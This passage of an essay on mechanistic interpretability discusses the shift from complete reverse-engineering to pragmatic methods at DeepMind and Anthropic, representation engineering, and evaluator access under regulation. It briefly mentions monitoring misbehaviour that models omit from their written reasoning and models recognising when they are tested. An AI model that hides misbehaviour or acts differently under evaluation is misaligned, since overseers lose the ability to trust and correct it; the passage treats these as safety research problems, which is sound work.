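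*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) answers part of this objection by pointing out that mechanisms exist at many levels. A biologist can give a mechanistic explanation in terms of organs, cells or molecules. The paper therefore rejects the charge that interpretability is reductionist. It argues that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose, and should not expect to find a single true one.

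This weakens the comparison with molecules but does little about edge cases, since a higher-level description may leave out even more detail. A better reply to the edge cases is that no person has to be able to grasp the whole explanation. The proofs about small networks are computer-assisted, and a computer can check millions of steps that no person would read. AI may also be able to produce much of the explanation. Google DeepMind's team expects to need this as models grow, and notes that today's automated interpretability agents are "the worst they will ever be". But developers would then have to trust the systems that produce the explanation, unless they can check its conclusion independently.

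Hendrycks prefers a top-down approach called representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the underlying circuits. It has useful applications, but researchers still have to show that a pattern that tracked honesty in their experiments will track it on untested inputs. Steering with such patterns sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. Meteorologists can trust their high-level models because they compare forecasts with the weather every day, but developers have no such record for rare, dangerous failures.

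Hendrycks wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". This is no longer fair, because Anthropic now uses interpretability in its audits and investigations of real incidents. But these uses do not require a complete account of a model, so they do not refute his doubts about such an account.

### The turn to practical uses

The two companies best known for this research have largely stopped making complete understanding their main goal. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that seem important for safety and measures progress on tasks it can test today. It considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or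 precise", so it avoids projects that need high-confidence explanations.

Part of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. Nanda says the autoencoders were good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model's behaviour. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods such as probes and steering vectors did better. Solomon gives mechanistic reasoning a similar role in medicine.

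Anthropic moved in the same direction a year later. Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and finding out why unwanted behaviour occurred. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers need to learn more from the models' activations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

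Defenders of the ambitious programme can reply that the practical tasks are surrogate outcomes. A method that stops today's models from recognising tests may fail on a model that recognises them in another way, and the researchers might not notice. Only a nearly complete account could support premise 3, so researchers who stop pursuing one also give up on showing in advance that a model is safe.

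Pragmatists reply, with good reason, that developers are making decisions now. A complete account that arrives after the dangerous models will come too late to help, while partial methods have already exposed at least one misleading test result. Nanda also argues that researchers easily fool themselves without tasks that give clear feedback, and the dispute over group operations suggests this can happen even with tiny networks. The two programmes are compatible, since Anthropic still studies basic questions about how models work, as the experiments by Turner and colleagues show.

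Seth and Sankarapu see the change less favourably. In May 2026, they wrote that the largest laboratories were retreating from mechanistic research, and named Anthropic as the exception. Anthropic is less of an exception since its announcement in December. Seth and Sankarapu also worry that governments are meanwhile requiring more. They list 17 laws, guidelines and other instruments since 2019 that set requirements for AI, and argue that many of these presume evidence that independent evaluators cannot obtain, partly because companies do not routinely give them access to a model's weights and activations.

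Seth and Sankarapu propose modest changes. They want legal texts to limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry, and companies to extend the access they already give evaluators before a release. Evaluators could then use probes, swap activations between inputs to see what changes, and compare a model before and after training. Seth and Sankarapu's counterweight experiments suggest that evaluators would need rules for carrying out and interpreting these tests.

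Lan and colleagues propose developing such rules through a public platform where researchers can post replications, failures and criticisms of published explanations at any time. They want to turn the lessons into guidelines, which might require researchers to try a method on a randomly altered network, for example, or to report results on inputs they did not pick by hand. They cite GRADE, the medical scheme for rating evidence, as a precedent, but warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong.
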